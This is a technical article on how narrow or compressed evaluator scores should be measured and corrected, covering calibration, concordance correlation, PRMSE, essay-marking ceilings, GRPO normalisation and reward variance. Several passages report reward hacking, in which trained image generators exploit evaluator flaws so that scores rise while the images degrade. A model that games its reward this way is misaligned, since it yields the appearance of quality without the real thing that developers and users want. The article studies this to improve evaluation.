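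If the developer groups the items by score instead, the human ratings can be the ones that look compressed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) plots the average human rating of bias for each score given by a language-model judge. The human averages were higher than the judge's scores at the low end and slightly lower at the high end, and the paper describes the human ratings as more compressed. But this pattern would appear even if the raters used the whole scale, because the plot averages their ratings at each judge score. A line flatter than the diagonal on this plot corresponds to a calibration slope below 1, so if anything the judge's scores were too spread out for how well they predicted the human ratings.

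Drawing both plots is best, because grouping by rating shows where on the scale the evaluator loses differences in quality, and grouping by score shows whether a user can take a given score at face value.

### Concordance correlation coefficient

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, combines order, spread and mean in one number:

CCC = 2 × correlation × SD of scores × SD of ratings / (variance of scores + variance of ratings + (difference in means)²)

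The concordance correlation coefficient equals the ordinary correlation if the evaluator's scores and the human ratings have the same mean and standard deviation, and is closer to zero otherwise. For the original evaluator it is 0.72 / 1.36 = 0.53.

| | Halved | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD ratio | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Response slope | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
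| Calibration slope | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CCC | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mean squared error | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The CCC is lower for the halved evaluator than for the original, but it is higher for the stretched evaluator, even though the stretched scores are further from the ratings. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, prove that a smaller squared error need not mean a higher CCC. They rewrite the coefficient as 2 × covariance / (mean squared error + 2 × covariance). Stretching raises the error from 0.64 to 0.80, but the CCC still goes up because the covariance rises from 0.36 to 0.60. A developer who selects models by CCC, or trains on it, will therefore get scores that spread like the ratings, whether or not the evaluator has enough information to justify that spread.

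### What correlation misses and absolute error rewards

The correlation is the same in all three columns of the table, so a developer who reports only correlation cannot detect compression. Correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average.

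Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items, has the same weakness. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a person and a language model rate how useful code was before and after another model tidied it up. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the model's ratings showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the person's did. With one human rater and 20 pairs, we can't tell which was closer to the truth.

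Mean absolute error does depend on scale, but it can be lower for an evaluator that has collapsed to a single score than for one that can tell better clips from worse ones. Suppose an evaluator can sort clips into two equal groups but cannot tell clips within a group apart. In the better group, 60% of the clips are rated 3 and 40% are rated 5. In the worse group, 60% are rated 3 and 40% are rated 1. If the evaluator gives each clip its group's average, 3.8 or 2.2, its mean squared error is 0.96, compared with 1.6 for an evaluator that always answers 3. But its mean absolute error is also 0.96, while the constant evaluator's is 0.80, because the median minimises absolute error and is 3 in both groups.

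Exact agreement, the share of items on which the evaluator gives the same rating as the human, has a similar flaw when one rating is very common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included a baseline that gave constant answers regardless of the chatbot reply being rated. On HelpSteer2, this baseline matched the human rating 60.0% of the time, compared with between 39.2% and 54.6% for Jev and three large language models.

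If an evaluator gives every item the same score, its scores have no variance, so their correlation with anything is undefined. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes an example with targets between 40 and 60, where always predicting the mean, 50, gives a mean absolute error of only 5.2. A reasonably low error alongside an undefined correlation therefore suggests mean collapse.

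### Correcting for rater noise

Even an evaluator that predicted every clip's true quality exactly would have an SD ratio of 0.8, the square root of the reliability. Its correlation with the ratings would also be 0.8, so it would meet the benchmark. If each clip had only one rating, both figures would fall to about 0.55.

The calibration slope stays the same however many people rate each clip, but the other measurements change, so it is hard to use them to compare evaluators tested on different datasets.

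Researchers in educational testing solve this with the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares scores with true quality instead of with ratings:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true quality / variance of true quality)

A value of 1 means the scores are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than giving every item the average. True quality can't be observed, but *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) explains how to estimate both quantities if at least some items have two or more independent ratings.

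Start with the ratings' error. When two people rate the same item, half the average squared difference between their ratings is the error variance of one rating. In the running example the squared difference averages 2.88, so the error variance is 1.44, and a four-rater average has a quarter of that, 0.36. Subtract 0.36 from the variance of the averages, 1.00, and 0.64 remains as the variance of true quality. Subtract it also from the evaluator's mean squared error against the ratings, 0.64, and 0.28 remains as its error against true quality. Then

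PRMSE = 1 − 0.28 / 0.64 = 0.5625

This is the square of the evaluator's correlation with true quality, 0.75, and no rescaling of the scores can increase it. In general, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, write it,

PRMSE = ρ² − (difference in means / SD of true quality)² − ((ρ × SD of true quality − SD of scores) / SD of true quality)²

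where ρ is the correlation with true quality. For the halved evaluator the last term is (0.3 / 0.8)² = 0.14, and its PRMSE is 0.42. So a developer could regain 0.14 by rescaling, while the gap between 0.5625 and 1 comes from missing information that only a better model or a richer input could supply. Stretching the scores to the SD of the ratings costs even more and leaves a PRMSE of 0.31.

The accuracy lost to that stretch depends on how well the scores correlate with true quality. Casabianca and colleagues applied it to a writing task whose automated scores correlated 0.993 with true quality, and PRMSE fell only from 0.986 to 0.979. The popular adjustment of matching the SD of the ratings therefore does little harm when the correlation is that high.

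Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated essays with known true scores. They compared one scoring system's scores with those from different pairs of raters, whose agreement varied widely from pair to pair. The system's scores stayed the same throughout, but its R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the pair. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, around the correct value of 0.80.

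The estimate needs a lot of data. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen items with two ratings each, or about 500 if the correlation between raters is above 0.65. With 100 items and raters who correlated at 0.40, some estimates came out around 1.6, which is impossible for the true value and indicates that the sample is too small. The listeners in the running example agree even less, with a correlation of 0.31. The method also assumes that rater error is random and unrelated to the item, so it counts any bias that all raters share as true quality.

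Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 for using automated scores without further evidence, and the running example falls below it. They based this on one item in an English test for schoolchildren, whose automated scores they made worse in various ways. In a shortened version of the test, using the original automated scores instead of human marks changed the proficiency level of 1.2% of pupils. Adding noise, which reduced PRMSE to 0.46, raised this to 10%, but widening the spread of the scores, which reduced PRMSE to 0.68, raised it only to 1.3%. The threshold is a rough guide, and it helps to know which term of the formula causes a low value.

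They also mention an item with a PRMSE of 0.25 and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.86. QWK, the usual agreement measure in essay marking, penalises disagreements by the square of their size and is nearly the same as the CCC. When the means are almost equal, as they were here, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43 if both come from the same data. The low PRMSE is more likely to come from a small or unusual sample of double-rated answers than from a real flaw in the scores.

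### How high agreement with essay marks can go

Uto used reliability to work out, in April 2026, how high a QWK an essay-marking model can reach when the human marks are noisy. The theoretical ceiling is the same as for correlation, the square root of the reliability. The "human-like" ceiling is what a model would reach if it made errors as large as a single marker's:

human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one mark × reliability of the average)

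In the running example this is √(0.31 × 0.64) = 0.44, so a fifth listener's ratings would correlate 0.44 with the average of the other four. The evaluator's correlation is 0.6, so it already predicts that average better than another listener would.

Uto calculated both ceilings for ASAP, a set of English school essays on eight topics, and for ELLIPSE, a set of English learners' essays marked on six traits. Each essay had two markers. The table shows averages over topics or traits. It includes results for a standard model that Uto trained, based on the language model BERT, and for a stronger published model on each dataset. The published results are based on slightly different marks or test essays.

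| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between two markers | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT-based model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, both models are well below the theoretical ceiling, although they exceed the agreement between two markers, which researchers often treat as the limit. If the markers share a bias, the real ceiling is lower than the formula gives.

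The ceiling assumes that the ideal model's scores are rescaled to match the spread of the human marks. Without rescaling, a perfect evaluator in the running example would have a CCC of 0.78 instead of 0.80, and the loss grows as reliability falls. To reach the ceiling, the evaluator would have to spread its scores more widely than true quality varies.

### A worked case: typed decision models

In Agrawal and Mamidi's study, Jev's humour scores look like a clear case of compression. The middle fifth of the scale held 58.73% of Jev's scores but 20.40% of the human averages. The SD ratio was 0.576 and the response slope was 0.202, so headlines half the scale apart in human ratings were, on average, about a tenth of the scale apart in Jev's.

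Dividing the response slope by the SD ratio gives the correlation, 0.202 / 0.576 = 0.35. By the benchmark, the SD ratio should also be 0.35, but it is 0.58, so the scores are spread too widely for how well they correlate with the human ratings. The calibration slope is 0.61, so minimising squared error would mean narrowing the scores further, by about two fifths. Stretching them to match the human histogram would increase the error.

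The same calculation works for the other pairs of model and task in the study, which also covered Clef Flash, a Cloudflare model. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Task and model | Human ratings in middle fifth | Scores in middle fifth | SD ratio | Response slope | Correlation | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Jev | 20% | 59% | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
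| Humour, Clef | 20% | 40% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Humour, Decider | 20% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Helpfulness, Jev | 32% | 29% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness, Clef | 32% | 19% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness, Decider | 32% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Summaries, Jev | 18% | 8% | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Summaries, Clef | 18% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
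| Summaries, Decider | 18% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

All nine calibration slopes are well below 1, so none of these models is over-shrunk, even those whose scores spread much less than the human ratings. This is plausible because the models had not been fitted to these ratings, so nothing in their training would have matched the spread of their scores to their accuracy on these tasks. The slopes might differ on an ordinary mix of items, because Agrawal and Mamidi took half of each sample from items on which the raters disagreed more.

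The humour results also show that absolute error can mislead. Clef ranked the headlines best, with a rank correlation of 0.55 against Decider's 0.38, but its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.200 against 0.158. Judging from the spread of the human ratings, always answering with their average would give an error of roughly 0.17, lower than Clef's. Clef's error probably came mainly from scoring too high. When Agrawal and Mamidi gave it a rubric with seven levels instead of four, its average score fell by 0.05 and its error by 0.04, with almost no change in the ranking. A developer could remove such an offset by subtracting a constant.

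For the summaries, the choice of human raters matters more than any of these corrections. Each human average combined ratings from three experts and five crowd workers, and Jev's scores correlated 0.60 with the experts' ratings but only 0.06 with the crowd workers'. The two groups hardly agreed, so their differences are not the random error that reliability and PRMSE assume. Before measuring compression on such data, a developer has to decide whose judgment the evaluator should predict.

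## Judging whether the narrow range does harm

Halving every score's distance from 3, as in the running example, leaves the clips in the same order. So does any other increasing function, meaning one that always turns a higher score into a higher score. The evaluator still ranks the same pairs correctly and picks the same best clip, so a narrow range alone doesn't reduce its discriminative power.

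Some uses of an evaluator depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an evaluator is always optimal for this if it ranks every answer correctly, however close together its scores are.

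The guarantee covers single items but not averages. Suppose one synthesiser has two clips that both score 3.0, and another has clips that score 1.5 and 4.7. The second has the higher average, 3.1. If the evaluator compresses only the top of the scale, so that 4.7 becomes 4.3, the second average falls to 2.9 and the synthesisers swap places. Uniform compression toward 3 cannot change their order, because it moves every average toward 3 by the same proportion.

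### Rounding, cut-offs and combined scores

The table compares the two evaluators with the true quality of the clips, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| | True quality | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share that rounds to 3 | 47% | 60% | 90% |
| Pairs that tie after rounding | 33% | 43% | 82% |
| Share above 4.0 | 10.6% | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| Cut-off that passes 10.6% | 4.0 | 3.75 | 3.375 |

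Narrowing the range of scores is harmless until they are rounded to whole numbers. Rounding lowers the original evaluator's correlation with true quality from 0.75 to about 0.68, but it lowers the halved evaluator's to about 0.48. Stretching the scores afterwards cannot separate clips with the same rounded score, so a developer who needs whole numbers should widen the scores before rounding.

A fixed cut-off causes a different kind of harm. If a company releases only clips that score above 4.0, the halved evaluator will pass about 4 of every 10,000 clips, although more than 1,000 deserve to pass. A developer who flags the worst items, as Samsung does with new versions of its voice products, would face the same problem with a cut-off of 2.0. But the halved scores still contain the information needed to select clips, since a cut-off of 3.375 passes exactly the clips that the original evaluator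 passes at 3.75.

The original evaluator also passes fewer clips than it should, because the evidence is seldom strong enough to justify a 4. About two thirds of the clips it scores above 4.0 are truly above 4, but it finds only 30% of all such clips. At a cut-off of 3.75 it finds about half of them, but then only about half of the clips that pass are truly above 4. Rescaling the scores can't remove this trade-off, so the company has to choose between missing more good clips and passing more that fall short.

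Narrow scores also lose influence when a developer adds them to other scores. The halved evaluator's scores account for 8% of the variance of the sum when added to an unrelated score with an SD of 1.0, compared with 26% for the original evaluator's. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give answers that were both good and varied. They multiplied the quality and diversity scores instead of adding them, partly because a sum can favour whichever score has the larger scale.

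### Noise between one scoring and the next

Compressing scores does no harm if it shrinks the noise along with the differences between items, but it does if the noise is added afterwards. Suppose each scoring adds a random error with an SD of 0.3, as a language model might if it samples its answers. The original evaluator's correlation with true quality falls from 0.75 to 0.67, and the halved evaluator's falls to 0.53. Averaging four scorings per clip would bring the halved evaluator back to 0.67.

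Repeating the same request can miss much of this noise. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three language models score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. The models scored each plan five times unchanged and then in 55 versions that differed only in wording, order or layout. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical text the same score every time. But on medium and good plans for eight people, its scores for different versions of the same plan had a variance of about 1.6 (an SD of about 1.25 points on a 10-point scale). Averaging repeated scores of identical text would not reduce that variation.

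When Gemini scored the plans against a fixed rubric instead, the variance for eight people fell to 0.82. That is an improvement only if the gaps between good and bad plans did not shrink as much. An evaluator that gave every plan a 6 would have no noise, so the useful measure is noise relative to the gaps between items.

### Group-normalised training and the "illusory advantage"

Narrow scores have attracted most attention in reinforcement learning, where the evaluator serves as a reward model. A popular method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model in training produces a group of outputs, often eight, and the evaluator scores each one. The method then computes an "advantage" for each output:

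advantage = (reward − group mean) / group SD

Training raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of outputs with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Some variants leave out the division, but *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that many implementations still divide by default.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this division for a failure in training image generators. Images made from the same prompt tend to look alike, and pointwise evaluators, which score one image at a time, give them almost the same score. If σ is the SD of the rewards in a group, an image whose reward is Δr above the group mean has an advantage of Δr / σ, so when σ is tiny, even trivial differences in reward become large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this the "illusory advantage". They argue that it pushes the generator towards reward hacking,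 in which it exploits the evaluator's flaws and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

Researchers trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several evaluators. With HPSv2, which predicts human preferences between images, the reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160 and the colours became badly oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2 had the smaller spread of scores within groups and failed sooner. This fits the theory that a smaller spread leads to earlier failure, but two evaluators with different flaws are weak evidence for it.

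Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each score with a win rate. A pairwise evaluator compares every pair of images in the group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight images, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They also tested a version that converted UnifiedReward's pointwise scores into win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts.

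| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise evaluator | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that stability comes mainly from the switch to relative comparison, because it greatly reduced the dark drift even with the old scores. On UniGenBench, however, the switch accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over UnifiedReward scores. The rest came with the new evaluator, which probably just judges images better. With the remedy, computing the rewards took only 7 seconds per training step, up from 3, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random.

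The automatic measures of image quality do little to settle the question. All four that Wang and colleagues report rose after training with HPSv2, even though the images were visibly oversaturated.

### Small gaps or noisy gaps?

The 1/σ in the derivation cancels out because the reward differences it multiplies are proportional to σ. Rewards of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. GRPO would therefore train a model the same way with the halved evaluator as with the original. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the gap between the rewards.

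There is a small exception because implementations usually add a tiny constant to the SD to avoid dividing by zero. If the SD is as small as that constant, the advantages shrink. *Expand and Prune* (2025) also finds that rewards cluster near the group mean in image generation, but concludes that the clustering makes advantages vanish, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' worry. Its formula supports that conclusion only when the SD is small enough for the constant to matter.

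The cancellation also undermines one of the reasons Wang and colleagues give for using win rates, that they are more spread out than scores, because Pref-GRPO divides the win rates by their SD too. If the comparisons among eight images are consistent, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers, which may be part of why they helped. With consistent comparisons the largest advantage is 1.53, whereas a single outlying score among eight can have an advantage as high as 2.65.

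The division does change how much each group counts. Suppose the evaluator's error has an SD of 0.3 in every group. In one group the answers really differ, with a true SD of 0.5, and in another they are nearly equal, with a true SD of 0.05. Real differences make up 74% of the variance in rewards in the first group but only 3% in the second, yet GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same size. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be about half as large as the first's, so its noise would do less damage, though still some.

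Li and colleagues make this argument in general form, treating each reward as true quality plus noise. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves the related result that, with the division, the error of the estimated update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often noise gives an answer the wrong sign, so that training discourages a better-than-average answer or encourages a worse one. For an answer one SD from the group mean,

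probability of the correct sign = Φ(√(signal variance / noise variance) / √(1 − 1/G))

where G is the number of answers in the group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, the sign is right 98% of the time if the real differences have four times the variance of the noise, 86% if the variances are equal, and 70% if the noise has four times the variance. The formula contains only the ratio of the variances, so a squeeze that affects both equally changes nothing.

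In September 2025, Li and colleagues tested removing the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with a learned reward model scoring eight answers to each. Without the division, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. Both tests use another language model to compare answers. The answers also became slightly more varied. In two other versions of the training that also rewarded diversity, removing the division again improved the AlpacaEval result, although in one of them the Arena-Hard result fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error.

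On maths problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, dividing by the SD made little difference. This fits the noise explanation, because these rewards contain almost no noise. But pass-or-fail rewards also limit how much the division can do. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the SD is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a reward averaged over many people's choices. If 40 people name items they like and a recommendation matches only one person's choice, the division can magnify that vote up to 40 times.

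Removing the division also changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, which could explain some of Li and colleagues' gain. Still, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with finely graded rewards, where training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from image generation. It finds that two common evaluators, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS-v2.1, a successor to HPSv2, give very similar scores to images from the same prompt. In the paper's example, CLIP scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369,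 although the smaller differences in the second set are more likely to be noise.

They divide by the SD of the whole batch of prompts instead of each group's own SD. If a batch contained just the two groups in their example, the advantages in the narrow group would be a tenth as large as those in the wide one. Dividing by the batch SD would still cancel a uniform compression of all the scores. They also raise each reward's distance from the group mean to a power above 1, which shrinks small gaps further. Training FLUX.1-dev with ordinary GRPO reduced its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while their method raised it slightly, to 0.67. Because their method makes both changes at once, this comparison does not show how much the batch SD contributed. On a separate test with long prompts, the generator's score fell from 69.2 to 65.7 with ordinary GRPO and to 68.3 with their method.

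Dividing by the group SD can still help. In *GDPO* (2026), small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, and the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the division helped a model with 2 billion parameters, despite the possible 40-fold magnification.

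The division can also undo a developer's attempt to keep a doubtful reward small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what happens next. The training code pooled about 200 steps and divided by their SD, which cancelled the small coefficient on the extra reward. Individual steps had advantages of magnitude 5 to 9, and training collapsed.

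Before blaming compression for reward hacking, a developer should check whether the small gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality. One way is to take pairs of outputs whose scores differ by about 0.01 and ask people which is better. If people agree with the evaluator well over half the time, the gaps carry information that GRPO can use. If they agree only about half the time, GRPO is magnifying noise when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and widening the scores would not help.

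### Low reward variance and slow training

Without the division, narrow rewards cause a different problem. If all of a model's likely answers score between 2.99 and 3.01, changing how often it gives each one can raise its average reward by at most about 0.01. The objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, is then almost flat, so training has little gradient to follow.

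Razin and colleagues prove that this slows learning even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. To raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount, training needs a time of at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The variance here is among answers that the starting model is likely to give to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty, the length of the answers and the model. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. It assumes very small steps and exact knowledge of the slope, which real training has to estimate from samples.

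This result depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6, but a developer can undo this exactly by halving the penalty and doubling the step size. Razin and colleagues therefore assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and their experiments put all the reward models on a common scale. Low variance then mostly means that a reward model fails to separate the answers that the model being trained tends to give, even if it separates other answers well. ProxyMOS had a similar weakness with the best speech sources.

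The same reward model can therefore work well for training one model and poorly for training another. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified kind of model and observed it with several Pythia and Llama models, for which different public reward models worked best. RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, produced the largest increase in its own reward, but true quality did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

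In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with a method that subtracts a baseline from each reward but does not divide by the SD. They used a strong existing reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgment. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and made a sixth by moving the true reward's values closer together without changing their order. Accuracy is the share of pairs of Pythia's own answers that a reward model ranks correctly.

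| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Correct order, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 |

The low-variance model with the perfect ranking raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall again through reward hacking. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted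 the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations rest on about six reward models. Among the five that Razin and colleagues trained, variance and accuracy on Pythia's own answers rise together, so those five alone cannot show which of the two made training faster. The best evidence for variance is the sixth model, because training with it was slow even though it ranks answers perfectly.

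In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues also multiplied the rewards by a constant, which did not change the pattern. They suggest that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated slope, and larger rewards magnify the noise as well. GRPO's division also rescales rewards, but separately for each group. When a group's rewards hardly differ, it therefore turns a small update into a larger but unreliable one.

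Developers can instead focus on prompts where the rewards do differ. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards, and favours high-variance prompts in training. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend dropping prompts whose outputs all score about the same. However, the proof concerns improvement in the reward, and a noisy evaluator can produce high variance on a prompt even when the answers are equally good.

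Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, replace each group's rewards with the values that have the largest possible variance while keeping the same mean, staying within the allowed range and never putting a worse answer above a better one. All the new rewards are at the ends of the range, except for at most one in between. If four answers are equally likely and have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, their new rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

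Yang and colleagues report much faster training than with ordinary GRPO. The greater variance cannot be the direct cause if GRPO then divides by the SD, so the gain must come from the new shape of the rewards. In the example, the gap in advantage between the two middle answers grows from 0.9 to 2. However, the adjustment adds no information about quality, and it discards the evaluator's ranking of the two best answers by giving them the same reward.

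## Choosing a loss function

A loss function measures the error that training minimizes. Developers who find their evaluator's range of scores too narrow often replace squared error with a loss that widens it, but the wider range may carry no extra information. In the running example, with bell-shaped distributions and plenty of data, all the losses below would rank the clips the same way and differ only in how far apart they place them. Part of this holds more generally. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, proves that the scores with the smallest expected squared error also have the highest possible correlation with the ratings.

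With limited data, a network may still rank items better when trained with one loss than with another. To find out, a developer has to measure changes in ranking separately from changes in the scale of the scores.

### Squared and absolute error

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, split squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (SD of ratings − SD of scores)² + 2 × SD of ratings × SD of scores × (1 − correlation)

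For the evaluator in the running example, this is 0 + 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. The middle term is smallest when the scores spread as widely as the ratings. But the last term grows as the scores spread out, because a wider spread makes every mistake in the order add more to the loss. The sum of the two terms is smallest at the usual benchmark, where the SD ratio equals the correlation. Unless the correlation is perfect, training should therefore leave the scores less spread out than the ratings, though Yan and colleagues describe it as driving the spread of the scores toward that of the ratings.

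In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), a language-model judge showed the usual compression. Its scores for 195 counselling sessions had an SD of 0.44, against 0.99 for the experts' ratings. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.49 in one domain and 0.52 in another, so the ratio of the two SDs, also 0.44, is close to what its accuracy warrants. The paper recommends collecting more sessions at the extremes, since only two in the pool were rated 1. The extra sessions could help the judge recognize very bad ones, but unless the developer weights them back down, it will also predict extreme scores too often.

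Absolute error trains the evaluator to predict the median rating. With bell-shaped ratings the median equals the mean, so the scores are the same as with squared error. With skewed ratings the scores can be more or less spread out than with squared error. Suppose a model cannot tell five clips apart and listeners rated them 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Squared error is lowest if the model scores every clip 4, while absolute error is lowest at 5, a score that barely reflects the one bad clip. Absolute error can also cause mean collapse when one rating is very common.

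### Agreement losses

The most common alternative is to train on 1 − CCC, which optimises the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) directly. This loss is popular in speech emotion research, where a well-known series of contests switched from squared error to CCC as its measure, as Pandit and Schuller recount. One contest entry, *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), gives this reason for its choice of loss.

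If the means agree and the ratings have an SD of 1, then for scores with an SD of s

CCC = 2 × correlation × s / (1 + s²)

At a fixed correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient is highest when s = 1, so stretching the scores alone raised the running example's evaluator from 0.53 to 0.60. Stretching them further, to an SD of 1.5, would lower it to 0.55.

Kim, Luta and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, show that for linear models the scores with the highest CCC are simply the least-squares scores, stretched:

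CCC-optimal score = mean + (least-squares score − mean) / correlation

In the running example, stretching changes a score of 4.2 to 5.0. The CCC of the stretched scores equals their ordinary correlation with the ratings. To test the CCC loss fairly, developers can therefore train one model on squared error, stretch its scores in this way, and then compare its CCC with that of a model trained on the CCC loss. Any remaining difference comes from one model ordering the items better.

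The CCC loss stretches scores more when their correlation with the human ratings is lower. The stretch multiplies the smallest possible squared error by 2 / (1 + correlation), which adds 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at 0.6. Below 0.5, the stretched scores have a larger squared error than a model that gives every clip the mean.

This trade-off is sometimes worthwhile. According to *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), CCC-optimal scores have the smallest squared error of all scores with the same mean and spread as the ratings. They suit cases where people will use scores and ratings interchangeably. Kim and colleagues give the example of a formula that converts an older eye scanner's readings into those of a newer one. An exam board that mixes human and machine marks and awards grades by fixed cut-offs has a similar need.

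The CCC loss spreads the scores more when the ratings are noisier. The scores have an SD of 1.0 with four listeners per clip and 1.44 with one, though the SD of true quality is only 0.8.

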